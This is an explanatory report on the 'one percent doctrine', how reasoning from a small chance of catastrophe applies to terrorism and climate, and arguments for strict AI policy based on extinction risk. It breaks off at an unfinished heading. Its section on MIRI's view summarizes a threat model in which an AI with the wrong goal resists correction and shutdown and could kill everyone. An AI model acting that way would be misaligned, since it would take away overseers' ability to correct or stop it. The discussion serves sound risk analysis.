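# The one percent doctrine and arguments from a small chance of AI extinction

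## What was the one percent doctrine?

The one percent doctrine is a rule for dealing with catastrophic threats that Dick Cheney, then US vice president, reportedly laid down in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Under the rule, the government had to respond to a one percent chance that terrorists were getting help with a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in his 2006 book, *The One Percent Doctrine*. The phrase has since become shorthand for reasoning that focuses on how bad a disaster would be and neglects how likely it is. Critics of strict policy on artificial intelligence (AI) see the same reasoning in arguments that start from a small chance of human extinction.

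### The briefing

The intelligence that prompted the remark concerned two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed. According to *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins 2002), Mahmood worked on the secret centrifuge program that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs, and later designed the Khushab reactor, which can produce enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. He sympathized with the Taliban and had described Pakistan's nuclear capability as the property of the whole Muslim community. By 1999 senior officials reportedly wanted him away from the reactor, and he left the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission that year. Majeed, a specialist in nuclear fuels, retired in 2000.

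In June 2000 the two men set up Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a charity for relief and development work in Afghanistan, then under Taliban rule. By May 2001 it had nearly finished a flour mill. Its larger projects needed the Taliban's permission, and its directors came to know people well outside the Taliban's ministries. In August 2001 Mahmood and Majeed met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an extract from Suskind's book that *Time* ran in 2006, places the meeting around a campfire in Kandahar. Pakistani officials described to the *Washington Post* two or three days of talks at a compound in Kabul. Both accounts may be right, since UTN's directors visited Afghanistan repeatedly.

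George Tenet, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), later recounted in his 2007 memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, how the news reached Cheney. A Western intelligence service gave the CIA the report of the campfire meeting. Separately, a CIA officer secretly met the head of Libyan intelligence, Musa Kusa, and asked whether he had heard of UTN. Kusa answered that UTN had tried to sell Libya a nuclear weapon and that Libya had declined. The CIA believed him, partly because it knew that Libya already had a supplier, the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and did not need another. Another intelligence service had reported that UTN was offering Libya expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A charity of retired engineers is more likely to have had expertise to sell than a finished bomb.

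In late November Tenet took all this to the White House. He brought Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who ran the agency's work on weapons of mass destruction, and an analyst Tenet names only as Kevin K. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. Kevin K. replied that on a traditional assessment it probably did not, but he could not assure the vice president of that.

In Suskind's version, Cheney had already remarked that the country faced a new type of threat, improbable but enormous in its effects, and needed a new way of dealing with it. His answer, which is the doctrine, was that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to make a nuclear bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the matter was not about analysis, or about finding a preponderance of evidence, but "about our response".

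Much of the doctrine's meaning is in that addition. Intelligence work ordinarily runs in a sequence: officers collect evidence, analysts judge how likely a threat is, and officials choose a response to fit the judgment. Kevin K.'s "probably not" came out of that sequence. Cheney was refusing to wait for a preponderance of evidence, the standard in American civil courts, which requires a claim to be more likely true than false. That refusal is unremarkable, since nobody waits to evacuate a building until a fire is more likely than not. The doctrine is bolder in holding that the response should not vary with the probability once it is above one percent, so that a remote chance, an even chance and a proven fact call for the same action.

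The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron described the change in the London Review of Books in 2008. Officials used to say that they must do Y if X had happened, and they put their effort into finding out whether it had. Under Cheney's rule, they say that they must do Y if there is even the smallest significant chance of X, so finding out whether X has happened loses its purpose. Nobody reports that Cheney told the analysts to believe the bomb existed. They could still think the chance was one percent, but the government would act as if the bomb certainly existed.

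### How good is the evidence that he said it?

Suskind was not at the briefing, so his wording depends on the memory or notes of people who were. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, he read the passage aloud and said the briefing took place in the White House Situation Room. The interviewer named Tenet, Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, as taking part, and Suskind said staff from the CIA and the National Security Council were also there.

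Officials contested other parts of the book when it came out. Suskind had reported that an al-Qaeda cell came within 45 days of releasing cyanide gas in the New York subway before al-Zawahiri called the attack off. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, told ABC News that reports so specific are usually made up, and former officials told CNN that the timing was less definite than Suskind reported. The cancellation has better support. Mowatt-Larssen's 2010 report, *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, also says that al-Zawahiri dropped the plan in favor of "something better". John McLaughlin, Tenet's former deputy, rejected the book's claim that the captured operative Abu Zubaydah was unimportant. These disputes are a reason to read Suskind with some care, but none of them concerns Cheney's remark, and there is a witness to that remark.

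Tenet confirms that Cheney said something of the kind, but his version differs from Suskind's in three important ways. Tenet says that President George W. Bush was present. He applies the one percent to the chance that al-Qaeda already had a nuclear weapon, while Suskind applies it to the chance that Pakistani scientists were helping to make one. And in Tenet's version, Cheney says that "you have to pursue it as if it were true". That is a milder instruction than treating it as a certainty, because analysts can pursue a lead as if it were true in order to find out whether it is.

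Tenet also thinks people have misread the remark. He is convinced that Cheney did not mean officials should ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every threat to national security. Tenet was writing after the book had made the phrase notorious, and he had his own part in those years to defend, so his reading of Cheney's intentions deserves less weight than his memory that Cheney said the words. He still writes that conventional risk assessments no longer applied to weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists, and that the government had to rule out any possibility of the terrorists' success. He disagrees with Suskind mostly about how widely the rule was supposed to apply.

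Cheney described the fear behind the doctrine in the American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President by Time Magazine* (2006), four months after the book appeared. He told the magazine that the ultimate threat was now 19 men in the middle of an American city with a nuclear weapon, rather than 19 men armed with airliners. Neither he nor the interviewers mentioned the one percent remark.

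Suskind himself makes the largest claims for the doctrine. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he told an interviewer that the rule guided American policy for years and made mere suspicion the threshold for using the country's power. The phrase "fact-based or not", which Consortium News quotes from the same page of the book as the remark, is also Suskind's wording, not Cheney's.

### What happened to the scientists

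Pakistani authorities had already detained Mahmood and Majeed at American request on October 23, 2001, about a month before the briefing, and had questioned the rest of UTN's board too. Tenet thought little of the questioning, in which the interrogators treated the men with the deference due to eminent scientists and let them go home each night.

The first result of the November meeting was that Bush told Tenet to leave for Pakistan the next day. Tenet described the campfire meeting to President Pervez Musharraf, who objected that they were talking about men hiding in caves, and that his experts thought a nuclear weapon was well beyond such people. Tenet told him the experts were wrong. He asked for a more vigorous investigation of UTN, a look at certain people in the Pakistani army and intelligence service, and an inventory of Pakistan's nuclear material. Musharraf agreed, and a team of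 American experts arrived to give polygraph tests. On December 20, Bush added UTN, Mahmood and Majeed to the list of supporters of terrorism and ordered their assets frozen.

Under the harder questioning, Mahmood confirmed the August meeting and produced a rough, hand-drawn bomb design that he had shared with al-Qaeda's leaders. According to Tenet, Mahmood had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Bin Laden asked, what if we already have it? Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical. Another al-Qaeda leader showed the visitors a canister that may have held something radioactive. According to Pakistani officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, the scientists said that bin Laden had some radiological material from an Uzbek militant group, and that they told him he could not make a nuclear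 weapon out of it.

Pakistan never tried the two men. In late January 2002 its officials said that they had broken their oath of secrecy but would not be charged, reportedly because a trial would embarrass the country and might expose nuclear secrets. The men went home to something close to house arrest. Mahmood failed half a dozen lie detector tests, which he blamed on his age and blood pressure. In March 2002 he denied having discussed nuclear weapons and said that he had asked bin Laden for $3 million for development projects. Years later he told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that he had been raising money for a technical college in Kabul. A senior member of the atomic energy commission put the chance that the two men had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "zero-less than zero". Albright and Higgins thought the evidence favored the view that Mahmood and his colleagues had passed on nuclear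 secrets or arranged for others to do so, though they noted that months of investigation had left American officials without a definitive explanation. Tenet concluded that the CIA and its partners had apparently disrupted UTN at an early stage.

Whether one percent was a fair figure depends on whether we use Suskind's wording or Tenet's. In Suskind's version, the figure was the chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda toward a nuclear weapon. They were, if a sketch and a conversation count as help, so in hindsight the chance was far higher than one percent. In Tenet's version, the question was whether al-Qaeda already had a bomb, and the analyst's answer, "probably not", still appears to be right.

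In the Mahmood case, the United States sent its intelligence chief abroad, pressed an ally, tested suspects and froze bank accounts. It did not go to war over the case. It was already fighting in Afghanistan over September 11, and the invasion of Iraq, which Waldron and other critics connect with the same doctrine, was sixteen months away. A government that treated the risk as one percent and weighed it against the drawbacks of acting would have done much the same, because these steps had very minor drawbacks compared with a nuclear explosion in a city. Since ordinary prudence recommends the same response as the doctrine here, testing the doctrine requires a different case, in which the response has serious drawbacks.

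### The argument about AI, and some terms

Some researchers and campaigners think that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Many of them put the chance well above one percent, but some also argue that policy need not wait for agreement on a high number because even a low one is bad enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, has said that even a one percent chance would be unacceptable. This report uses "the small-chance argument" to mean the claim that a low probability of human extinction from AI, such as one to a few percent, is enough to justify a given policy, which might be anything from compulsory safety tests to a halt in development. Cheney's remark and the small-chance argument both use a small probability of an immense loss to justify action, but they may not treat the probability in the same way.

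Comparing the two takes a little vocabulary from the study of decisions. Suppose a family is twenty minutes into a drive when someone wonders whether the stove is still on. They put the chance at one percent that it is on and will start a fire, and such a fire would do $50,000 of damage. The *expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

expected loss = 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

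If turning back costs $40 in time and fuel, and gets them home before the fire starts, they should turn back. If it means missing a flight that costs $2,000 to replace, they should drive on, or better, telephone a neighbor who has a key. (Much of what the CIA did about Mahmood was a way of telephoning the neighbor.)

If they turn back, they will most likely find the stove off. That is a *false positive*, an action against a danger that was not real. If they drive on and the kitchen burns, that is a *false negative*, a failure to act against a real danger. In a hundred such scares, a family that always turned back would waste about 99 trips and prevent about one fire. The hundred trips would cost $4,000 and the fire would have cost $50,000, so the rule is a good one even though the stove is nearly always off. At $2,000 a trip, the same rule would cost $200,000 to prevent the same fire. So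 neither a long run of false alarms nor the horror of a single false negative proves whether a precaution was wise. To judge that, one has to know how much harm each error does and how often each will happen.

The family can check the stove, but governments often cannot tell afterward which error they made, or whether they made one. In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with weapons of mass destruction within two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen asks whether officials had exaggerated the threat, the intelligence was mistaken, or someone had stopped the attack. The absence of an attack is consistent with all three explanations.

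In debates about AI, the probability is usually called *p(doom)*, meaning a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Like the family's one percent, it is a judgment, since there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. People also mean different things by it. Some count only the death of everyone, while others include a permanent loss of human control over the future. The period they have in mind may be the next ten years, this century, or all of time. Some assume that AI far beyond human ability gets built, while others allow for the chance that it does not. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of such AI this century, and a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone if it is built, could honestly report a p(doom) of either 10 percent or 5 percent. People may also assume that governments will take precautions, or that they will not, and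 a listener needs to know which before accepting the number as an argument for precautions.

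## What does treating one percent as a certainty do to a decision?

The family with the stove could be sure of preventing the fire by turning back. Most precautions are less reliable. If they telephone a neighbor who is at home only half the time, the call removes half the risk, so it is worth half as much to them. A general test for precautions has to allow for this. On the ordinary test, a precaution is worth taking if

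p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, and C is the full cost of acting. For the telephone call, the left-hand side is 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $250, and a call costs next to nothing. C has to cover everything that people give up by acting, including money, lives and any new dangers that the precaution creates.

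Cheney did not state his rule as a formula, but the most direct translation of treating a one percent chance as a certainty "in terms of our response" is to set p to 1 once it reaches 0.01. The government then compares r × L with C, which overstates the benefit of acting by a factor of 1/p, or a hundredfold at one percent, tenfold at ten percent and twofold at fifty percent.

Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral candidate in political science at MIT, made the point with household numbers in his 2008 article *The Terrible "Ifs"*. Nobody should pay more than $100 to insure against a one percent chance of a $10,000 problem, but someone who thinks the problem is certain will pay anything up to $10,000. (Real customers do pay insurers somewhat more than the expected loss, because one large loss hurts more than many small premiums. They do not pay a hundred times more.)

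His example also shows that the doctrine limits what is worth spending, since even a certain loss of $10,000 is not worth $11,000 to prevent. A precaution that costs less than $100 is worth taking whether the loss is treated as one percent likely or as certain, and one that costs more than $10,000 is not worth taking in either case. The doctrine changes the decision only when the cost is between those amounts, but that range is proportionally very wide, and a war to prevent a much larger loss can easily fall within the equivalent range.

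### A threat to half a million people

In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar at Harvard, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke, imagine a one percent chance each year of an attack with weapons of mass destruction that would kill 500,000 people. That comes to 5,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a government could halve the risk for one year by a military action that would kill 10,000 people. The action would save 0.01 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 2,500 lives on average, fewer than the 10,000 lost, so it would be expected to do more harm than good. If the government treats the attack as certain, the same action appears to save 250,000 lives and seems clearly justified.

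A government that took this action every year for a century would lose a million lives. Without the action, it could expect about one attack in that time, so halving the chance would save 250,000 lives on average.

| Chance of an attack this year | Average lives saved by the action | Lives saved if p is set to 1 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2,250 | doctrine does not apply | none |
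| 1% | 2,500 | 250,000 | 100 times |
| 4% | 10,000 | 250,000 | 25 times |
| 10% | 25,000 | 250,000 | 10 times |
| 50% | 125,000 | 250,000 | 2 times |
| 100% | 250,000 | 250,000 | none |

Under the doctrine, the apparent benefit of acting jumps from 2,250 lives to 250,000 when an analyst raises an estimate from 0.9 to 1 percent, then stays the same if the estimate rises to 90 percent. Yet nobody can tell a 0.9 percent chance of an unprecedented attack from a 1 percent chance, while good intelligence might establish whether the chance is closer to 1 percent or 90.

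Under the ordinary test, the probability at which the decision changes depends on the action. Rearranging the formula gives a break-even probability of C / (r × L), which here is 10,000 / 250,000, or 4 percent, so the analysts should try to find out whether the chance is above or below 4 percent. An action with a smaller C would have a lower break-even probability, and for most police work it would be far below one percent.

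The ordinary test can also favor drastic action against a one percent threat. If the same military action halved the risk for ten years instead of one, it would save about 25,000 lives and pass the test. Stern and Wiener would also add a "catastrophe premium" for deaths that happen together, because the 3,000 deaths of September 11 upset Americans more than 40,000 separate deaths on the roads. They suggest that a one percent chance of 500,000 deaths at once might be worse than even 50,000 individual deaths. A premium that large would multiply the benefit by ten, so the one-year action would pass too.

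It is debatable whether a death should count for more because many others die the same day. A war that kills 10,000 people is also a mass disaster, so some of the premium should apply to the harm done by the war. But a premium included in L is at least explicit, so people can argue about it. Setting p to 1 applies a hundredfold premium to a one percent danger and only a twofold premium to a fifty percent danger, and it is hard to think of a reason why the premium should shrink as a catastrophe becomes more likely.

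The cost of acting, C, can be as uncertain as the probability of the threat, p. Before the invasion of Iraq, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the war and its aftermath would cost between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, not counting deaths and injuries. The Bush administration appeared to expect less than $100 billion. Stern and Wiener accept that a low probability of Iraqi weapons, together with predictions of a cheap and safe war, could have justified the invasion on the ordinary test. But they doubt that anyone did the calculation carefully, and they think a careful one could well have counted against invading.

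### What else could Cheney have meant?

Cheney was talking in a briefing, and people in briefings exaggerate. He may have meant something more sensible than the literal rule.

Cheney may have meant only that a small chance of an enormous loss is a serious danger. That is true, and the expected loss measures that danger. Five thousand expected deaths a year is more than the toll of September 11 every year. Benjamin Friedman, a critic of the doctrine, agrees that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify expensive defenses against an unlikely catastrophe. If this is all Cheney meant, he did not make the hundredfold error. But the expected loss depends on the probability. A ten percent chance justifies up to ten times the sacrifice that a one percent chance does, so officials need analysts to tell them which they face. This reading therefore explains Cheney's alarm but conflicts with his remark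 that the matter was not about analysis.

Tenet's wording, in which officials must "pursue" the possibility as if it were true, suggests an order to investigate. The arithmetic strongly supports such an order. If investigators could find out for certain, and in time, whether the attack in the example was coming, they would find no plot in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, and the government would not need its military action. In the remaining case it would act, losing 10,000 lives but saving 250,000. So investigating would save 0.01 × 240,000 = 2,400 lives on average. Taking the military action without investigating would lose a net 7,500 lives on average (10,000 minus 2,500).

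Real investigations are slower and less conclusive, so they are worth less, but a one percent chance still justifies a great deal of investigating. Under this reading, it does not justify acting before the answer comes in, or continuing to act if the answer is no. The investigation also has to test whether the threat exists. The Senate intelligence committee found that the guidance to American agents collecting intelligence on Iraq was based on the assumption that the weapons existed, and that none of it directed them to find out whether Iraq had any. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, complained that for the Bush administration "unaccounted for" equaled "existing". The committee blamed groupthink, and nobody has shown that Cheney's remark caused this, but it is what one would expect of people who pursue a lead as if it were true and forget that it may be false.

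A third possibility is that Cheney was correcting a bias. Officials tend to round small probabilities down to zero, and a rule that rounds them up might offset that tendency. This explanation has some merit. Stern and Wiener think that people generally understate the risk of rare disasters because they have no experience of them or would rather not imagine them. They cite the political scientist Peter Feaver's list of eleven times between 1949 and 2003, from the first Soviet bomb to Libya's secret program, when a country's weapons program turned out to be more advanced than American intelligence had thought.

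Yet a correction should be about as large as the bias. Officials who act on a tenth of the true probability should multiply by ten and keep paying attention to the evidence. The timing was also wrong, because officials who already lean toward alarm do not need a rule that pushes them further. Stern and Wiener argue that after a disaster, people swing from understating the risk of another to overstating it, and Cheney spoke two months after September 11. The British inquiry into the Iraq intelligence, under Lord Butler, observed that memories of past failures can lead agencies to overestimate the next threat. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, noticed that analysts also have a selfish motive for bleak assessments, since an analyst who proves right is a hero, and if the analyst proves wrong, everyone is too relieved to complain.

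Cheney may have used "one percent" to mean "we cannot rule it out" rather than to give an estimate, since the analyst could not assure him that al-Qaeda had no bomb. People have long argued about what to do when nobody can rule out a grave danger, and most of that argument concerns the environment.

### The precautionary principle in the war on terrorism

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dangers that science has not yet confirmed. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions move the burden of proof, for example from the regulator to a company that wants to sell a new chemical, so that the company must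 show the chemical is safe.

Stern and Wiener argue that the United States applied this principle to terrorism in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. The Bush administration promised to act against threats before they were "fully formed", even if it did not know when or where an enemy would attack. Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive war, against an imminent attack, from preventive war, against a state that might become a threat later. The administration used the word "preemptively" but was describing preventive war. Stern and Wiener see the same step in environmental policy when regulators move from known hazards to merely possible ones.

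The speeches are also similar. Bush said in 2002 that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". The same year, Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down.

The burden of proof also shifted. During the 1990s, the United States and the Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before they could tighten sanctions or intervene. By December 2002, the White House press secretary was telling reporters that the burden lay with Saddam Hussein. He could hardly have met it. Handing over some weapons material would have raised the suspicion that he was hiding more, and his accusers would have called a denial stonewalling. A manufacturer has the same trouble proving that a chemical never causes harm, though it can at least run trials.

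Stern and Wiener also noticed that the right tends to favor precaution in national security and oppose it on health and the environment, while the left does the reverse. The German foreign minister Joschka Fischer, a leader of the Green Party, asked the United Nations whether there were "new and definite findings and facts" about Iraq. Chemical companies ask Greens for the same kind of evidence. Bush, who was prepared to act on uncertain intelligence, had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on global warming, citing incomplete scientific knowledge. His administration's head of regulatory policy called the precautionary principle a mythical concept, like a unicorn.

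The French economist Olivier Godard objected that the Iraq war does not fit the better versions of the principle. The European Commission's 2000 version, for example, requires a scientific assessment of the risk, a proportionate response, and a comparison of benefits and costs. Stern and Wiener reply that the war fits the more aggressive versions, which lack these safeguards. Both points seem right, and they place Cheney's rule among the aggressive versions. A government that follows the Rio wording doesn't wait for proof, but it still looks for cost-effective measures, so it can use p × r × L > C with an uncertain p. Cheney's rule, taken literally, does not allow that calculation.

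Stern and Wiener hoped that the reversal would embarrass both camps into judging each precaution by its consequences, and they proposed that a White House office review security measures, as one already did for environmental regulations. Benjamin Friedman is more skeptical. He thinks people mostly use talk of uncertainty to disguise preferences they already hold about which dangers matter. In his view, hawks worry more than doves about enemies but accept more risk from what governments do to stop them, so they are no more cautious.

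### Sunstein's repair

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but tries to save part of it. His main objection is that precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks also forbids precautions. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he applies this objection to Cheney's one percent doctrine. If people gave up every course of action with a one percent chance of causing significant harm, he argues, they would probably be paralyzed (quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Quick Note on Sunstein and the Precautionary Principle*).

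In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower principle, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case where catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to see how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe.

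The first two grounds are reasons to do the ordinary calculation properly. Only the third, that the probabilities are unknown, could justify departing from it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known. The formula can't be applied without a value for p. One possible replacement is the *maximin* rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

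The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million might take A, but someone with no idea of the odds would do well to take B, since the extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot.

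Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about the gains that the safe option gives up, and could hardly accept the risky option's worst outcome. Gardiner added that the worst outcome must be a realistic possibility, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe.

Sunstein thinks these conditions are sound but cover only easy cases. If people can avoid a catastrophe with almost no sacrifice, they should, and they hardly need a principle to justify it. The harder cases are those where the precaution requires a large sacrifice. For these he suggests a rough balancing that doesn't use probabilities. Officials should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by ruling it out. Suppose that a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose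 $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, because a $10 million loss is worse than no change. Sunstein thinks officials might reasonably allow the technology, since the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. If the worst case were mass death and the gain were a slightly cheaper detergent, the same balancing would favor a ban.

He also thinks that complete ignorance is fairly rare. Officials can often place a probability within a band, such as 1 to 5 percent, even if they can't be more precise. The ordinary test can still settle many decisions within such a band. In the example of the 500,000 deaths, with r at 0.5, a chance between 1 and 5 percent means that the precaution saves between 2,500 and 12,500 lives. The government should take the precaution if it would cause 2,000 deaths and refuse it if it would cause 20,000. It needs another way to decide only if the number falls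 between the two limits, as the 10,000 in the example does. If every probability in the band is tiny, Sunstein agrees with the economists that following maximin would be excessively cautious.

The best available defense of Cheney's rule comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sunstein also discusses, but it covers only part of the rule. Writing about nuclear power, Elster argued that people who cannot judge the odds should act as though the worst possible outcome were certain. Cheney reportedly told the CIA nearly the same thing. But Elster was comparing options whose best outcomes were equally good, so the cautious choice did not sacrifice a better best outcome. His argument also applies only when nobody knows the probability. If one percent was a real estimate, Cheney had a probability and should have used it. If it meant only "we cannot rule it out", then treating the worst as certain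 could be reasonable where the response gave up little, as with the Pakistani scientists, but it would not be enough to justify a war.

Sunstein raises AI as another possible case, since some people fear it could cause human extinction and there are no past frequencies for estimating the chance. He doubts that the rule about caring little for the gains applies, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. His own balancing makes the matter less clear, because extinction is so much worse than the other bad outcomes. He ends his essay with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

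### Doing "the Cheney thing" on climate

If the doctrine were a general rule about catastrophes, it would apply to climate change. In 2006 Sunstein wrote on his blog that Cheney seemed to be endorsing the same principle as environmentalists, and that Al Gore could be understood as arguing for it on climate. Chris Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, complained that the American government had applied the doctrine only to military and terrorist threats, although even the most determined denier must put the chance of man-made warming above one percent.

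In December 2009, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman proposed extending the one percent doctrine to climate change. Three weeks earlier, someone had hacked and published the emails of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In his column, which the Cayman Compass also ran as *Going Cheney on climate* (2009), Friedman argued that the emails did not change the decision. When a problem has even a one percent chance of occurring and is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, he wrote, "I buy insurance". He called this "doing the Cheney thing on climate".

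A homeowner pays a small premium for fire insurance because a fire is unlikely, and an insurer who thought the fire was certain would charge the price of the house. The insurance argument therefore supports spending on climate in proportion to the danger, while Cheney's rule would support spending as if catastrophe were certain. Jim Manzi (2009), in *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game*, argued that the insurance analogy fails once one puts in actual numbers for the damage and for the cost of cutting emissions. He also argued that people who retreat from scientific projections to mere possibilities are restating Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. His demand for numbers is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who says the premium is too high.

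Friedman's column also contains a different argument, which hardly depends on the one percent. He wrote that if climate change turned out to be a hoax, Americans who had built a clean-power economy would have paid higher energy prices for a while, but would have gained cleaner air, a better trade balance and less dependence on oil dictators. A sympathetic post, Climate Shifts' *The precautionary principle and climate change* (2009), went further and said that these added benefits made it irrelevant whether man-made warming was real. Such benefits reduce C. If they were larger than the expense, C would be negative and the policy would pass at any value of p, including zero. Whether they are that large depends on energy economics, not on Cheney's rule.

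Bertram and Climate Shifts also apply the one percent to the wrong event. Both use it for the chance that man-made warming is happening, but the p in the formula has to be the chance of the particular loss L. Scientists can be sure that the planet is warming and still be unsure whether the result will be costly or catastrophic, so each outcome needs its own probability. Friedman is more careful, since he treats the warming as established and the severity as "a game of odds".

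The most direct complaint against Friedman, made on the Volokh Conspiracy, is that he quoted Sunstein's blog without mentioning that Sunstein rejects the principle for both terrorism and climate. Sunstein does favor serious action on climate, but on other grounds. The same post suggested a reply on Cheney's behalf, that a terrorist attack is a single event while the harms of climate change accumulate slowly. This difference may affect r and C, because a government can sometimes stop a plot outright and can adjust its climate policy as it learns more. But it does not explain why a one percent chance should count as a certainty for terrorism and count for little for climate change.

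Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, uses psychology to explain how Americans actually behaved. He argues that no country can take precautions against everything, so each one chooses which dangers to guard against. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. In one experiment, students read about an invented disease and imagined having it. Those given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were much more likely to catch it than those given vague ones, such as an inflamed liver.

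After September 11, Americans could picture a terrorist attack far more easily than a death from climate change. This difference in availability does not fully explain their reluctance to act on climate change, because Europeans could picture climate deaths no more easily and were much readier to act. Sunstein suggests that people also weigh costs and benefits roughly and intuitively. Cutting emissions would have been unusually expensive for the United States, and many Americans believed that they would lose more than they gained. He admits that he cannot establish this hypothesis, because nobody had collected good comparative data on how different countries see risks. But it would explain why people demanded action on a one percent chance of a terrorist bomb while wanting proof of climate change before acting on it.

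## Which arguments about AI rest on a small chance of extinction?

Cheney's rule dealt with improbable threats, but many people who want strict AI policy think extinction is quite probable, so their arguments need no special rule for small chances. It helps to sort such arguments by the lowest probability at which each would still work, and by what its supporters want governments or companies to do. That minimum may be far below a supporter's own estimate. For example, a driver who thinks her brakes have a 30 percent chance of failing can truthfully say that a one percent chance would be enough to send her to a mechanic.

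### Extinction as the likely result

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, think disaster is close to certain on the present course. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like today's techniques and understanding. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* reaches the same conclusion more briefly.

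According to the essay, there is no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level, since transistors already switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI that can carry out long and difficult projects has to keep working toward a goal when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent spoils its plan. Developers can't reliably choose that goal, because they train AI systems instead of writing their behavior line by line, and good behavior in training doesn't prove that a system has the goal they wanted. A system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, because changing its goal or switching it off would prevent it from reaching the goal it already had, and if it killed everyone, developers could not learn from the mistake.

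MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon, and they want governments to halt AI development. Cheney's error of treating a small chance as a certainty would hardly matter here, because raising 90 percent to 100 percent exaggerates the benefit of a precaution by only about a ninth. Someone who rejects MIRI's conclusion therefore has to dispute the 90 percent, or argue that a halt would fail or do more harm than good, rather than object that MIRI is following a one percent doctrine.

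### Chances of ten to fifty percent

Other researchers give lower but still substantial figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, once said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives his more recent range as 10 to 20 percent. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

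The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause in AI development. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* cites AI researchers' average estimate of a 14 percent chance of "very bad outcomes", such as human extinction, once someone builds superintelligence. The group asks whether readers would board a test flight if the engineers thought the plane had a 14 percent chance of crashing.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote that there is about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and that the time to pause is now. He doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects his view that researchers have not settled the basic debates about AI safety and won't do so before it is too late to change course.

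Cheney also refused to wait for the analysts to finish. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent has little need of his rule, since treating that chance as certain only doubles the apparent benefit of acting. Treating a 10 percent chance as certain multiplies the apparent benefit by ten, and the case for the pause then depends more on what would be lost by pausing.

### One percent and below

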